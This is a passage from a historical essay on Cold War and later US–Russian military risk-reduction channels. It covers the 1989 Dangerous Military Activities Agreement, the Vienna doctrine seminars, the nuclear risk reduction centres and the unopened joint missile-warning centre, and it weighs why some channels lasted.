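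Some of the wording is loose. A crew must "take into consideration" the instructions it receives, which is weaker than a duty to obey them. The hosts must protect the visitors' equipment, but the annex does not expressly forbid them to examine it, so an American crew with secret electronics on board would have had good reason to worry.

The two governments also added an agreed statement that these procedures apply whether or not the host country knows why the other side's forces have entered its territory. Without it, an air-defence commander could have ignored the procedures until the crew of a silent aircraft explained why they were there. However, the agreement covers only unintended entry, and the statement does not help the commander tell a lost crew from one that is spying, since their aircraft could look the same on radar.

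### A laser encounter, step by step

Armed forces use lasers to measure distances and guide weapons, and a strong beam can blind a pilot. American officials were concerned about their use in tests and exercises, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pact on Accidental Clashes OKd*. Annex 1 lets the commanders on the spot speak directly, and a commander can be anyone in charge of a ship, an aircraft, a ground unit or a single vehicle. It sets these frequencies:

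| Who is calling whom | First call | After contact |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft to aircraft, or to the other side's air traffic control | 121.5 or 243.0 MHz, or 4125.0 kHz | 130.0 or 278.0 MHz, or 4125.0 kHz |
| Ship to aircraft | 121.5 or 243.0 MHz | 130.0 or 278.0 MHz |
| Ship to ship, or ship to shore | 156.8 MHz or 2182.0 kHz | No separate frequency |
| Ground unit or vehicle to another | 44.0 MHz or 4125.0 kHz | No separate frequency |

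If a Russian destroyer is about to test a laser rangefinder near an American patrol aircraft, and the beam could injure the aircrew, Article IV requires the ship's crew to try to warn them first. The ship's crew must also take suitable safety measures, whether or not the warning gets through.

The ship calls the aircraft on 121.5 or 243.0 MHz, the international aviation emergency frequencies. Milcom Monitoring Post's *Russian-US Procedures for Prevention of Dangerous Military Activities* (2013), a radio hobbyist's post that seems to repeat instructions for American aircrews, gives the call signs as "Bugel" for the ship and "Ivory Eagle" for the aircraft. Once both have said "Radio Contact", they move to 130.0 or 278.0 MHz. These working frequencies are not reserved for such calls, so other traffic may make them unusable.

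Under INCSEA, the same crews would call each other "Russian warship" and "U.S. aircraft". Both agreements can apply on the high seas, so a crew has to remember two sets of call signs and choose one, possibly within seconds.

If the ship's crew gives no warning and the pilot thinks a laser is hitting the aircraft, the aircrew must immediately try to contact the ship and ask its crew to stop. If the ship is using a laser near the place the pilot reports, its crew must investigate and switch the laser off if they find that it could injure the aircrew or damage the aircraft.

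If the aircrew cannot reach the ship by radio, or the ship's crew does not understand them, the aircrew uses the agreed signals. The agreement matches each visual signal with a fixed phrase and an "appropriate response" (Kulesa, Frear and Raynova, *Managing Hazardous Incidents in the Euro-Atlantic Area*, 2016). The response to a report of a dangerous laser, for example, is to investigate and stop any harmful use. Ships can also use the international code and the special signals from INCSEA, and two aircraft can use the standard interception signals.

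The U.S. Navy warns that aircrews find it extremely difficult to read a ship's flags, so visual signals are a poor substitute for radio here. The aircrew must therefore also try to contact others in their own forces, who can take up the matter through the agreement's other channels.

The main weakness is that the ship's crew decides whether its own laser is dangerous. The pilot has no right to check, and by the time the crew investigates, the injury may already have happened. The American crew can still collect evidence for a later complaint, and the Navy wants the same reports it requires for an INCSEA violation.

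### Jamming and command networks

If interference from a nearby exercise cuts a unit off from its headquarters, the unit may think an attack is starting. Article VI lets the unit tell the other side about the interference if it believes the other side is causing it and someone could get hurt. If the forces that receive the report find they are the cause, they must act quickly to stop it.

The people who receive the report only have to find out whether their equipment is causing the interference and deal with it. They do not have to admit that they jammed anyone on purpose. That should make it easier to comply, since an officer can blame a badly tuned transmitter and switch it off without embarrassing his government.

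Under the agreement, a crew that thinks a laser is endangering it "shall" try to make contact, but a unit that detects interference only "may" report it. The negotiators probably wanted to leave this choice to commanders, because a unit that complains about jamming reveals that the jamming works and may also give away which frequencies it uses.

In Annex 1's table of signals, the response to a report of dangerous interference is to investigate and, where appropriate, to stop it. Article VI does not expressly require the side that receives a complaint to investigate, but the annexes are part of the agreement, so this response is as binding as the articles.

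Still, the rule covers only interference that could cause injury or damage. Two armies that jam each other's radios during an exercise could each argue that nobody was in danger. Interference is also harder to trace than a visible beam of light, and a jammed unit may struggle to report the jamming by radio.

### How the military chiefs exchanged information

The agreement also set up a slower channel for discussing incidents afterwards. Under Article VII, the chief of the Soviet General Staff passed information to the American defence attaché in Moscow, and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff passed it to the Soviet defence attaché in Washington. The two navies already used their naval attachés in the same way under INCSEA.

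The chiefs did not use the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which had opened the year before and could have delivered a message much faster. The choice makes sense if they wanted to keep complaints between soldiers, because the American centre was in the State Department. Speed also mattered less at this stage, because the crews involved were supposed to handle anything urgent by radio, while the attachés dealt with explanations and evidence.

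Article IX created a Joint Military Commission, the regular forum Crowe had wanted. It was to meet at least once a year to consider whether both sides were complying, how to make their forces safer and how to improve the agreement. The agreement has no end date, but either government can leave six months after giving written notice.

### The cases the agreement left out

On the day of the signing, *Warriors as Diplomats*, an editorial in The Christian Science Monitor, contrasted the meeting in Moscow with the "darker days" when the Soviets shot down a Korean airliner and killed Major Nicholson. The agreement would not have covered either case, though readers could easily have assumed that it would prevent such deaths.

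American and Soviet officials told reporters that the agreement dealt only with unintentional acts and was not aimed at incidents like the Soviet shootdown of an airliner in 1983. This explanation is incomplete, because straying off course, as the airliner did, is also an unintentional act. The officials presumably meant that the Soviet decision to shoot was deliberate.

The definitions in Article I give a clearer reason. The agreement protects the two countries' military personnel and equipment, and the airliner was a South Korean civilian aircraft. The two general staffs could make rules for their own pilots but had no authority over other countries' airlines. Civil aviation also had its own international rules, from which the negotiators borrowed the interception signals.

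The exclusion is reasonable for an agreement between two armed forces, but it left a danger unaddressed. Kulesa and colleagues criticise the bilateral agreements for providing little binding regulation of encounters between military and civilian aircraft. They cite the European Aviation Safety Agency, which recorded 16 incidents over the Baltic in 2014 in which military aircraft did not cooperate with air traffic control, about three times as many as in 2012. In two of them, a collision would have been very likely without avoiding action.

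By Kryuchkov's account, the Soviets had been sure the airliner was spying. So even if the agreement had been in force and the aircraft had been American and military, they could have decided that the rules on unintended entry did not apply. The duty to keep calling the crew might have made them less certain, but only if they had been willing to call.

Nicholson's case falls outside the agreement for different reasons. He entered the Soviet site on purpose, and it was in East Germany, not on Soviet territory. His case also involved none of the other three dangerous activities. The promise to settle incidents without force covers only incidents arising from the listed activities, so it would not have protected him.

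The Black Sea collisions of 1988 do not fit either, because both sides acted on purpose. The negotiators stated separately that the agreement did not affect warships' right of innocent passage, which was the subject of the Jackson Hole statement three months later.

Even so, the agreement could have helped in less dramatic cases. A lost patrol, a damaged bomber or a careless laser operator could cause a dangerous incident even when everyone wanted to avoid one. In those cases, a shared frequency and an agreed next step might be enough.

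### Whether anyone uses it

According to Kulesa and colleagues, the Joint Military Commission had met only twice in the 27 years between the signing and November 2016. They describe the agreement as "relatively underused", although its rules remained in effect. In contrast, the two navies held INCSEA reviews in 2015 and 2016, when relations were already poor.

The American and Russian governments had also never designated a Special Caution Area. Either side could propose one, but the other could refuse. In an agreed area, the task force commanders would have to stay in contact and could take extra precautions. American officials had cited the Persian Gulf during the Iran–Iraq war as an example of a suitable area, but that war ended before the working group first met.

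Syria looked like a much better opportunity to use the 1989 agreement. In the autumn of 2015, Russian aircraft began operations there while an American-led coalition was also flying missions. That October, the two governments agreed on radio frequencies, a backup line on the ground and safe distances between aircraft. A Special Caution Area was meant to allow these kinds of precautions, but the governments negotiated a separate agreement for them. Russia insisted on keeping the text of the new agreement secret.

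The two governments did not use the 1989 agreement to keep their forces apart in Syria. One likely reason is that it applies only to American and Russian forces, whereas the agreement they made for Syria also covered other members of the coalition. They may also have found it easier to write a few rules for one airspace than to revive a commission that seldom met.

The next month Turkey, a NATO member, shot down a Russian bomber near its border with Syria, killing the pilot. Turkish officials said the pilot had ignored repeated warnings. Turkey had an incidents-at-sea agreement with Russia but none on dangerous military activities. Only four NATO members had one with Russia in 2016: the United States, Canada, Greece and the Czech Republic. It is uncertain whether such an agreement would have saved the aircraft, because Russian jets had repeatedly entered Turkish airspace in the preceding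 weeks and Turkish officers might not have accepted another entry as a mistake.

The difference between the two US–Russian agreements probably has much to do with who needed them. American and Russian ships continued to meet at sea, and their navies had a direct way to handle complaints. The two armies had mainly faced each other in Germany, which Russian troops left in the 1990s. Complaints under the 1989 agreement also had to go through the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, even when they came from a navy crew. No single service had as much reason to maintain the commission as the navies had to maintain their annual review.

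The agreement still appears in military instructions. The U.S. Navy's *United States and Russian Federation Incidents at Sea Including Dangerous Military Activities* (2021) updated the procedures for the 1989 agreement and INCSEA, after earlier versions in 1995, 1998 and 2008. This suggests that the Navy still considered the 1989 rules binding, but it does not show that crews used them. In a 2022 complaint about INCSEA, the Navy told its commands that they were reporting too few incidents with Russian forces, which weakened its position at the annual consultations.

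A pilot may have used the agreed frequencies to prevent an accident without anyone outside the two militaries hearing about it. The commission's record is easier to judge, and there is no clear sign that it has met since 2016. Crowe originally proposed a regular meeting, and without one the two sides have no routine occasion to update the rules their officers wrote in 1989.

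## The 1990 Vienna seminar on military doctrine and its successors

In January 1990, senior officers from more than 30 countries met in Vienna to discuss why their countries kept the forces they had. Carlucci and Crowe had already put that question to Soviet officers in bilateral talks. The DMA Agreement covered what crews should do after an accident, but it did not require the United States or the Soviet Union to explain why it kept its forces.

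The seminar was held under the Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe (CSCE), whose 35 members included the United States, Canada, the Soviet Union and almost every other European state. Two sets of talks had opened in Vienna's Hofburg palace in March 1989, according to the Los Angeles Times' *East-West Conventional Arms Talks Start*. The 16 NATO and seven Warsaw Pact states negotiated cuts in conventional forces, while all 35 CSCE states worked on confidence-building measures. The seminar grew out of the 35-nation talks, which President Bush hoped would "lift the veil of secrecy" from some military activities.

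### What the Warsaw Pact had promised

The Warsaw Pact's leaders adopted a statement on military doctrine in Berlin in May 1987, and East Germany asked the UN to circulate it (United Nations, *Letter dated 29 May 1987 from the Permanent Representative*, 1987). About a week earlier, the East German general Streletz had listed its main promises for his country's leader in *Letter, Fritz Streletz to Comrade Erich Honecker* (1987). The Pact promised that it would never start military action unless another state attacked it, that it would never be the first to use nuclear weapons, and that it had no territorial claims on anyone.

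The Warsaw Pact called its doctrine "strictly defensive". In *Eastern Europe's northern tier and proposed changes in Warsaw Pact military doctrine*, a paper for the research institute RAND, Stoecker (1988) suspected that Polish, Czechoslovak and East German officers might lack enthusiasm for the change because they worried about defending their own countries. Western officials were doubtful because the Pact's promises covered who would start a war or use nuclear weapons first, not how its armies would fight.

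In his speech at the United Nations in December 1988, Gorbachev promised military cuts that Western analysts could count. According to an analysis republished by the Roy Rosenzweig Center for History and New Media, he said he would cut Soviet forces by 500,000 people, disband six tank divisions stationed in East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary, and withdraw the units that specialised in assault river crossings. Those units mattered because an advancing army has to cross rivers quickly, while a defender can often destroy the bridges and wait.

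### Three weeks in Vienna

The seminar ran from 16 January to 5 February 1990. The Vienna Document 1990 describes the seminar's subject as military doctrine "in relation to the posture, structure and activities of conventional forces". Delegates therefore had to connect what they said about doctrine with forces that others could observe. They discussed doctrine first, then force posture, exercises and training, and military budgets.

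At least one of the chiefs came only for the opening. Turkish broadcasters reported that Turkey's chief of staff left for Vienna on 17 January and returned on 20 January, according to JPRS's *Arms Control* (1990), a collection of foreign news reports translated for the American government. Other delegates stayed to go through the details. A later JPRS issue lists East German newspaper reports on the structure of the country's army (26 January) and on cuts in its exercises (1 February).

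Bush asked General Powell to make the first American presentation. The White House press secretary, Fitzwater, said the CSCE was a natural place "to initiate a dialog among military experts". Two Czechoslovak reserve colonels later published extracts from the speeches, mostly those of NATO officers, in *Vojenská strategie* (Sládeček and Štěpánek 1992). They explained that their own army had until recently received deliberately distorted information about Western strategy.

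Powell said the United States had organised its forces to deter aggression rather than to wage war. He also addressed American sea power, which Akhromeyev had complained about to Crowe. Powell said the United States was like an island between two oceans and depended on crossing them for its security and prosperity, but that a navy could not seize territory or win a war by itself.

He said that NATO could not morally or politically justify an offensive strategy, and that American troops would stay in Europe only while governments and the public welcomed them. He also defended "flexible response", NATO's policy of keeping a range of conventional and nuclear options for answering an attack.

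General Moiseyev presented the official Soviet position. Several NATO officers told the seminar that the Pact's forces did not yet match its defensive doctrine.

### Defensive words and offensive forces

General Richard Vincent, speaking for Britain, welcomed the recent cuts but said the Pact's forces still exceeded any reasonable standard for defence in structure and types of weapons. Admiral Dieter Wellershoff, the head of the West German armed forces, said the Pact's larger forces and geographical position allowed it to launch a surprise attack and a large-scale offensive, which he called West Germany's central security problem.

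This was hard to dismiss. According to Sládeček and Štěpánek, Czechoslovakia had 200,000 soldiers and 4,585 tanks at the time, while France had 290,000 soldiers in its ground forces and 1,300 tanks. Defenders need tanks too, but a defensive doctrine alone does not explain why the smaller army had three and a half times as many.

Soviet officers could answer, as Akhromeyev had in 1988, that a defender must be able to counterattack. If so, the design of a division is more informative than the total number of tanks. A contemporary assessment republished by the Roy Rosenzweig Center for History and New Media concluded that the Soviet cuts would significantly weaken the army's ability to concentrate its forces for an offensive. The new motorised rifle divisions suited defence and were not organised for large attacks or counterattacks. The new tank divisions were better at holding ground than the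 old ones but kept "substantial offensive punch".

NATO's claims deserved the same test. Powell rejected offensive strategies, but in the same speech he explained that because NATO was outnumbered, it had to strike successive waves of attacking forces. Such strikes could reach far into Pact territory, and a Soviet planner might have struggled to tell preparations for them from preparations for an attack. NATO also kept the option of using nuclear weapons first, which the Pact had renounced.

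Sládeček and Štěpánek were much harsher about Moscow. They wrote that Soviet strategy had stayed essentially offensive from the 1950s until the Pact ended, and that its armies had practised little else. They recalled a 1961 exercise in Prague where General Antonov, the chief of staff of the Pact's joint forces, asked what a commander should do if two sources confirmed that a nuclear attack was 20 minutes away. The officer he called on decided to strike first. Without explaining further, Antonov told the officer that he was the aggressor, because "we" had declared that we would not use nuclear weapons first.

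The colonels wrote after the Pact had collapsed, when Czechoslovak officers had good reason to distance themselves from Soviet plans. But they had seen how Soviet strategy affected their own army, and an army's exercises are better evidence of how it would fight than a communiqué is.

### Explanations, contradictions and contacts

An exchange of this kind can explain what a state intends, expose contradictions between its doctrine and its forces, and bring officers into contact.

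The explanations were most useful where countries organised their defence differently. General Maurice Schmitt, the French chief of staff, said that France relied on its own nuclear weapons to persuade a stronger enemy that the damage it would suffer by attacking would outweigh the gains of victory. He said its conventional forces were meant to deal with smaller threats and to stop an enemy from getting around the nuclear deterrent. This could help a Czechoslovak officer understand why France had so few tanks, but he still could not tell whether the French government meant what Schmitt said, because a state planning an attack would also call its forces defensive.

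NATO already knew about the Pact's tanks, so the contradictions exposed at the seminar were not new to it. But the seminar let Vincent and Wellershoff raise them with the officers responsible, with neutral states present. There is no sign that this changed Soviet plans, and Gorbachev had announced the main cuts more than a year earlier.

As for contacts, the Polish delegate Konarski called the seminar a success, according to JPRS. The day after it closed, a Czechoslovak newspaper reported that General Slimák, the country's chief of staff, had met Powell. The 35 states also thought well enough of the discussions to plan another seminar for 1991. But Hungary and Czechoslovakia were negotiating the withdrawal of Soviet troops during the seminar, so relations between the armies would probably have changed quickly even without it.

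### From three weeks to two days

The second seminar took place in 1991, the year the Warsaw Pact dissolved. By then the CSCE states had adopted the Vienna Document 1990, under which they exchanged information every year about their forces and military budgets. This gave them figures to compare with what officers said about doctrine. They later revised the document several times, and the 2011 version encourages them to hold periodic high-level doctrine seminars. Miotto's *The Vienna Document 2011 and Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence* proposes drawing on that version for confidence-building measures on military AI.

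The third seminar took place in January 1998, after the CSCE had become the OSCE. About 350 representatives from the armed forces of 54 states met at the Hofburg for three days, according to the OSCE's *Seminar on defence policies and military doctrines concludes in Vienna* (1998). Another took place in 2001, and the seminars then followed a five-year cycle.

The purpose had also shifted. In 1990, the generals had been trying to judge whether the other side could attack them. At the fifth seminar, a speaker quoted in the OSCE's *Seminar on Military Doctrine promotes transparency, openness* said that countries needed to understand each other's doctrine so that their forces could work together in multinational operations. At the two-day seminar in February 2016, two years after Russia annexed Crimea, the stated aim was again to build trust and confidence (OSCE, 2016). Austria thought five years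 was too long between seminars and hosted extra meetings on doctrine in 2017 and 2019.

### The seminar of February 2021

The United States chaired the eighth seminar, which took place online on 9 and 10 February 2021 because of the pandemic. The organisers discouraged delegations from reading prepared statements and limited speakers from the floor to three minutes.

Russia's Defence Ministry declined its invitation for the first time in 30 years because of the "unfriendly policies of the West", according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Snubs European Security Panel in 30-Year First* (2021). Konstantin Gavrilov, Russia's chief arms control negotiator in Vienna, still spoke on the second day, the journalist Stephanie Liechtenstein reported in *In Historical First, Russian High-Level Delegates Absent from OSCE Military Doctrine Seminar* (2021). He objected to NATO flights and naval visits near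 Russia and to the alliance's battlegroups in Poland and the Baltic states. The other delegations therefore heard Russia's complaints but could not question a senior officer from Moscow about Russia's own forces.

The OSCE's official summary (2021) does not name the states that spoke from the floor. One long contribution on the second day was almost certainly Gavrilov's, because he used very similar wording in a statement that October. The delegate proposed moving large exercises back into the interior of countries and doing more to prevent dangerous military activities in the air and at sea, especially around the Baltic and the Black Sea. Within two months Russia was massing troops near Ukraine.

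Apostrophe's *Kremlin raises the stakes* (2021) reported that Ukraine's delegation presented its foreign intelligence service's assessment of the threat from Russia. According to the OSCE's summary, one delegation, evidently Ukraine's, said that military aggression was a reality in the region despite arms control, confidence-building measures and "peaceful doctrines", and asked how to change an aggressor's behaviour. A panellist answered that co-operation was key.

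Belarus's statement contrasted most sharply with a later deployment. Its representative, Major General Oleg Voinov, called for restraint in hosting foreign forces, even temporarily, according to Belarus.by's *Belarus advocates regional security system beneficial to all*. A year later, Russian troops who had arrived in Belarus for exercises invaded Ukraine from there.

The arguments about NATO had hardly changed since 1990, but the sides had reversed. General Chris Cavoli, who commanded the US Army in Europe and Africa, told the seminar that the large Defender Europe exercises were defensive. In his October speech to the OSCE, *Statement by Mr. Konstantin Gavrilov*, Gavrilov (2021) answered that NATO's preparations clearly went beyond what defence required, much as Vincent had said of the Warsaw Pact. He called Russia's own measures reactive and stressed that its latest doctrinal documents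 named no state as a likely enemy.

This was little help in judging what Russia would do four months later, because a doctrine sets out general policy, and a government can decide to invade a particular country without changing its doctrine.

### What the invasion says about doctrine talks

Critics can reasonably conclude that the seminars gave governments a place to offer reassurances that committed them to nothing. Ukraine had already argued much of this in 2021, and Russia's invasion in February 2022 strengthened the argument. Gavrilov complained instead that anti-Russian rhetoric had replaced the search for mutual understanding. He preferred practical military arrangements, such as INCSEA and the agreement on air safety over Syria.

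The seminar's defenders had claimed only that it improved mutual understanding, not that it helped predict attacks, which was the critics' test. Alexander Graef, a researcher at the University of Hamburg, told Liechtenstein that Russia and NATO had few such opportunities left to talk. An OSCE official said that no other forum brought together senior generals from all 57 member states to discuss threats and their armed forces. They were speaking a year before the invasion and did not have to explain what that understanding had achieved.

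A doctrine seminar cannot establish whether a government is telling the truth, as critics say, but officers may still learn something from one. Graef saw the Russian Defence Ministry's absence as a "carefully prepared political signal", which was useful to know, although Moscow might have sent the same signal out of anger over sanctions. To judge whether an attack was coming, other states needed to know where Russian troops were and what they were preparing to do.

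The Vienna Document gave states a procedure for asking each other about unusual military activity. In February 2022 Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania used it to request a meeting about activity in Belarus, and Ukraine requested one about the forces near its border. Russia refused to attend either meeting, according to Soyuz.by's *Russia will not take part in OSCE meeting on drills in Belarus*. The meetings would have dealt with specific deployments, which are harder to explain away than a general doctrine.

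The five-year cycle called for another seminar in 2026, but there is no clear public sign that it took place. The latest known seminar is therefore the one held online in 2021.

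## What made the Cold War channels last

The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers were still exchanging messages almost two years into Russia's full-scale war in Ukraine, while the DMA Agreement's commission rarely met even when relations were good. The table shows how the six channels worked and what became of them.

| Channel | Who ran it | What triggered its use | How often | How public | What it left out | Worst shock | Fate |
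|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liaison missions, 1946 | Military commands in Germany | Intelligence targets; disputes between commands | Over 600 American tours a year by 1983 | Tours secret, deaths public | Troop sites and restricted areas | Killing of Major Nicholson, 1985 | Closed at German reunification, 1990 |
| INCSEA, 1972 | The two navies | Close encounters at sea | One review a year, with gaps | Text public, complaints private | Submerged submarines, territorial waters | Soviet interference with the airliner search, 1983 | Probably in force; recent reviews unconfirmed |
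| NRRCs, 1987 | US State Department; Soviet, later Russian, defence ministry | Events that a treaty requires each side to report | Thousands of messages a year at their peak | Agreement public, messages confidential | Crisis bargaining, talks on doctrine | Russia's suspension of New START, 2023 | Probably open, with far less traffic |
| Chiefs and ministers, 1987 | Military chiefs and defence ministers | Invitations, later an agreed plan | Several senior meetings in most years | Visits public, talks mostly private | Negotiation on major disputes | Moscow coup, 1991 | Ended with the Soviet Union |
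| DMA Agreement, 1989 | The two military chiefs | Stray crossings, lasers, jamming | Two commission meetings by 2016 | Text public, complaints private | Deliberate acts, civilian aircraft | Syria, 2015, where the governments wrote a separate agreement | Still in US Navy instructions in 2021; little used |
| Vienna seminar, 1990 | CSCE, later OSCE, states | A date in the calendar | Later every five years | Speeches partly published | Checks on particular deployments | Russia's invasion of Ukraine, 2022 | No known seminar since 2021 |

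### Seven possible reasons

A narrow technical role seems to have helped the risk reduction centres last. Gottemoeller and Zhukov argue that limiting the centres' role allowed them to take on new treaties and partners over time. But the liaison missions had the vaguest role of the six channels and lasted 44 years.

The Hampton Roads Naval Museum partly credits INCSEA's success to the fact that naval officers, not career diplomats, managed the agreement. An officer who has commanded a ship can tell whether a complaint about a dangerous turn is reasonable. But the American risk reduction centre has also lasted, and it belongs to the State Department. Its staff are specialists too, but in passing messages, which they do every day.

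Routine use keeps a channel in working order. Operators were already using the line to Moscow every day when Richard Armitage needed it on 11 September 2001. However, Russia stopped sending notifications under New START after it suspended the treaty, even though they had been routine.

Reciprocity kept the missions open in 1985 because neither side could close the other's without losing its own. But it can also help wind an exchange down. The United States answered Russia's suspension of New START by withholding its own notifications, its twice-yearly data update and flight data from its missile tests, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Treaty between the United States of America and the Russian Federation*. Reciprocity deters a government from ending an exchange only if that government wants to keep receiving the other side's information.

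Agreed formats let a duty officer in Washington or Moscow send a launch notice without asking a minister. The DMA Agreement's formats are at least as detailed, but there is little sign that crews use them.

Privacy mattered most in the INCSEA reviews. The US Navy had a "FOR US-USSR EYES ONLY" stamp for the papers it took to them, according to the U.S. Naval Institute. Peter Schoette, an American diplomat who attended two reviews in the mid-1980s, recalled a Soviet admiral admitting that one of his pilots had broken the agreement and saying the pilot would be punished. The admiral would have found that much harder in front of reporters. But the missions survived the intense publicity that followed Nicholson's death, so privacy probably does more to help officers admit fault than to keep a channel alive.

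Winkler's history treats the annual reviews and the use of naval attachés as essential to INCSEA's durability, according to a review in Khabarhub, a Nepali news site. The DMA Agreement also called for a yearly meeting, but it rarely took place. Even INCSEA's review was delayed in 1985, when Defense Secretary Weinberger moved it from May to November after Nicholson's death.

INCSEA and the DMA Agreement are useful to compare because military officers modelled the second on the first. Both had a technical subject, military operators, reciprocal duties, agreed signals, private complaints and a yearly meeting. The encounters at sea that continued after the Cold War explain INCSEA's greater durability better than anything in the two texts.

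Shared interests may also have helped. *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement* points out that Washington and Moscow both wanted free access to the world's oceans. But that common ground had limits. When the navies discussed the 1988 collisions at their annual consultation, they found they interpreted the law of the sea differently, according to Eurasia Review's *Time For A US-China Incidents At Sea Agreement?*.

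### The missile warning centre that never opened

In September 1998 Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin agreed to share data from their systems for detecting missile launches. *Russia, U.S. Working on Joint Launch Notification* (Collina, 2010) recalls that American officials feared Russia's system was in such poor condition that it could cause a mistaken launch. A trial ran from 21 December 1999 to 16 January 2000, covering the change to the year 2000, which many people expected to disrupt computers. Eighteen Russian military personnel worked with Americans at a temporary centre on an air force base in Colorado, and the Clinton Library records that the trial went well for both sides.

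On 4 June 2000 Clinton and Vladimir Putin signed an agreement to set up a permanent Joint Data Exchange Center in Moscow. The White House's *Agreement on the Establishment of a Joint Warning Center* (2000) called the center the first permanent joint operation involving American and Russian military personnel.

The risk reduction centres carry advance notice of a country's own launches. The new centre would instead report what each side's satellites and radars had detected, in near real time if possible. If a Russian radar showed a missile rising from the Atlantic, officers could check whether American sensors had seen it too. A fault in the Russian system would probably not appear in the American data, so the comparison could expose a false alarm in time to stop a response.

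The White House's *Memorandum of Agreement* (2000) gave the centre nearly every feature that might have made it last, but the centre never opened and so never came into routine use. It had a narrow subject, and the two defence ministries were to run it with specially trained staff. Each country would appoint a head with equal rights and pay half the cost. Reports would follow a fixed format, with the launch time in hours and minutes and the direction in degrees. The information would be confidential, and a joint commission was to meet at least twice a year.

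Article 15 of the memorandum barred construction until the governments had agreed who would pay for any damage. The memorandum also left taxes and customs duties to be settled later. The two sides intended to open the centre after a year. But about a year after the signing, according to Fox News, Pentagon official Philip Jamison said Russia was insisting that the United States pay tax on the equipment it brought in and accept liability for the construction.

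Jamison was still working on the problem in June 2008, when lawyers and officials met in Moscow. A leaked cable, the State Department's *June 25, 2008 U.S.-Russia Joint Data Exchange Center (JDEC) Legal Experts Meeting* (2008), gives the American account. Asked what damage they had in mind, the Americans suggested an accident in the car park or a drunken visitor wrecking the computers. The Russian lawyers provisionally agreed that the two governments would not sue each other, but refused to give American contractors the same protection. Alexander Bavykin, who led the Russian lawyers, said his ministry could not justify that immunity to the Duma, Russia's lower house of parliament.

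Legal disputes over liability and tax probably delayed the centre through the years when both governments wanted it, and missile defence then gave Russia a reason not to want it. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation attributes the failure to the legal disputes, which did cause the early delay but could have been solved. The Arms Control Association's *U.S.-Russian Missile Center Faces Another Hurdle* reports that the same governments settled similar questions for a more contentious project in autumn 2006. The following April, two Russian officials told the association that the centre's future now depended on an American plan to put ten missile interceptors in Poland. Moscow did not want to reveal details of its warning system to a country building defences near its border.

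Presidents Obama and Medvedev tried to revive the idea in 2009. On 24 June 2010 they issued another statement promising to continue work on sharing warning data. The memorandum's original ten-year term had ended earlier that month, and the two countries had still not set up the centre.

The risk reduction centres avoided this trouble because the negotiators of 1987 had dropped the idea of mixed staffs. The two centres opened less than seven months after the signing and had no joint building to insure. A shared centre would have let officers discuss a puzzling signal face to face, but it needed several further agreements before anyone could send a message. This is only one comparison, but it suggests that a channel starts better if each side can run its own end from the first day.

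### Whether better relations explain the channels

Four of the six channels began between 1987 and 1990, when Gorbachev was improving relations with the West and then cutting Soviet forces. The channels may therefore have resulted from growing safety and done little to cause it.

The liaison missions do not fit this explanation. The commands agreed on them in 1946 and 1947 as relations were worsening, although they built on arrangements made during the wartime alliance. INCSEA is a mixed case. The 1972 and 1989 agreements both came after particularly hostile periods (The Moscow Times, 2015), but the period after a hostile one may well be a thaw.

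Hostility gave both sides a reason to want risk-reduction channels, but they usually had to wait for better relations to get them. Redden and Saunders list fear of escalation first among their three main reasons for INCSEA, but they also include the improvement in relations. They say there is too little information to weigh the reasons precisely. The planned summit clearly helped the negotiators finish. When Nixon announced that he would go to Moscow, Herbert Okun, the deputy head of the American delegation, said, "Baby, we have a deal here", because leaders like to have something to sign. Nunn and Warner's group proposed risk reduction centres in the tense year of 1983, but the governments did not agree on them until 1987.

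Some channels continued after relations worsened again, which a thaw cannot explain. The INCSEA reviews went on after the invasion of Afghanistan, the liaison missions kept touring after Nicholson's death, and the risk reduction centres stayed open after the invasion of Ukraine. The U.S. Naval Institute article overstates this point when it says that all other military contacts had stopped during INCSEA's difficult years in the 1980s, because the liaison missions continued throughout.

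Krepon (1998) argues that confidence-building measures helped to prevent hostilities in South Asia and the Middle East without any political reconciliation. If he is right, such measures can be useful even when political relations have not improved. But an absence of fighting can have many causes, including each side's fear of the other's weapons, so it is hard to tell whether the measures contributed, as it is for the Cold War.

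### Whether only the survivors are remembered

The list of seven features has another weakness. Historians write about INCSEA because it lasted, and a feature shared by several channels that lasted may have been just as common among those that failed. In *Rethinking Confidence-Building Measures*, Desjardins argues that supporters have oversold confidence-building measures, which take as much painstaking negotiation as other solutions and can fail just as easily.

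Of the six cases, the DMA Agreement's commission fell idle and the Vienna seminars appear to have stopped. Russia Matters also lists two US–Russia working groups outside the six, one on arms control from 2009 and one on computer security from 2013, whose work stopped in the wake of the Ukraine crisis. Senior diplomats led the arms control group, which was also responsible for trying to revive the Joint Data Exchange Center. The group's end modestly supports the view that a channel is more likely to last when the people running it are further from politics.

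Adding these cases reduces the problem but does not remove it. Nobody has a full list of the channels that officials proposed and abandoned, or that ended without anyone noticing, so we cannot calculate how often channels with a given feature survived. The Joint Data Exchange Center had at least six of the seven features on paper and never opened. There is still good evidence that particular features helped in particular ways, such as the privacy that let a Soviet admiral admit a fault, but not that a channel with all seven will last.

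### Open channels, fewer incidents and less risk of war

A channel's success can mean that it stayed open, that dangerous incidents became rarer or that war became less likely, and a channel can achieve one of these without the others. For example, the American and Russian navies reaffirmed INCSEA at their 2016 review after a year in which the Americans reported several aggressive encounters, according to Stars and Stripes' *Navy chief Russia US affirm safety at sea pact amid increased incidents* (2016).

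INCSEA is the channel most likely to have reduced incidents, but its supporters disagree about how much. John Warner, who signed it, wrote that it had greatly reduced their number. Pedrozo (2012) says that for forty years it "all but eliminated" unsafe behaviour. But according to Bogart, Winkler's book lists over 300 reportable incidents since 1972. That figure includes encounters with the Chinese navy, and many of the incidents may have been minor, so it is compatible with a large reduction but not with near elimination. Even a large reduction cannot be claimed for the missions, since detentions and other incidents continued through the 1980s.

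To show that a channel made war less likely, a historian would have to show that an incident could have led to war and that the channel prevented that. Redden and Saunders think such escalation was a real danger because the rivalry was global and a clash in one region could provoke a response in another. Bowers (2018), by contrast, argues in *Escalation at Sea* that low-level clashes are likely to be frequent in East Asian waters today but that sustained escalation is unlikely. If the same was true of the Cold War at sea, INCSEA may have prevented few wars, though it saved ships and lives.

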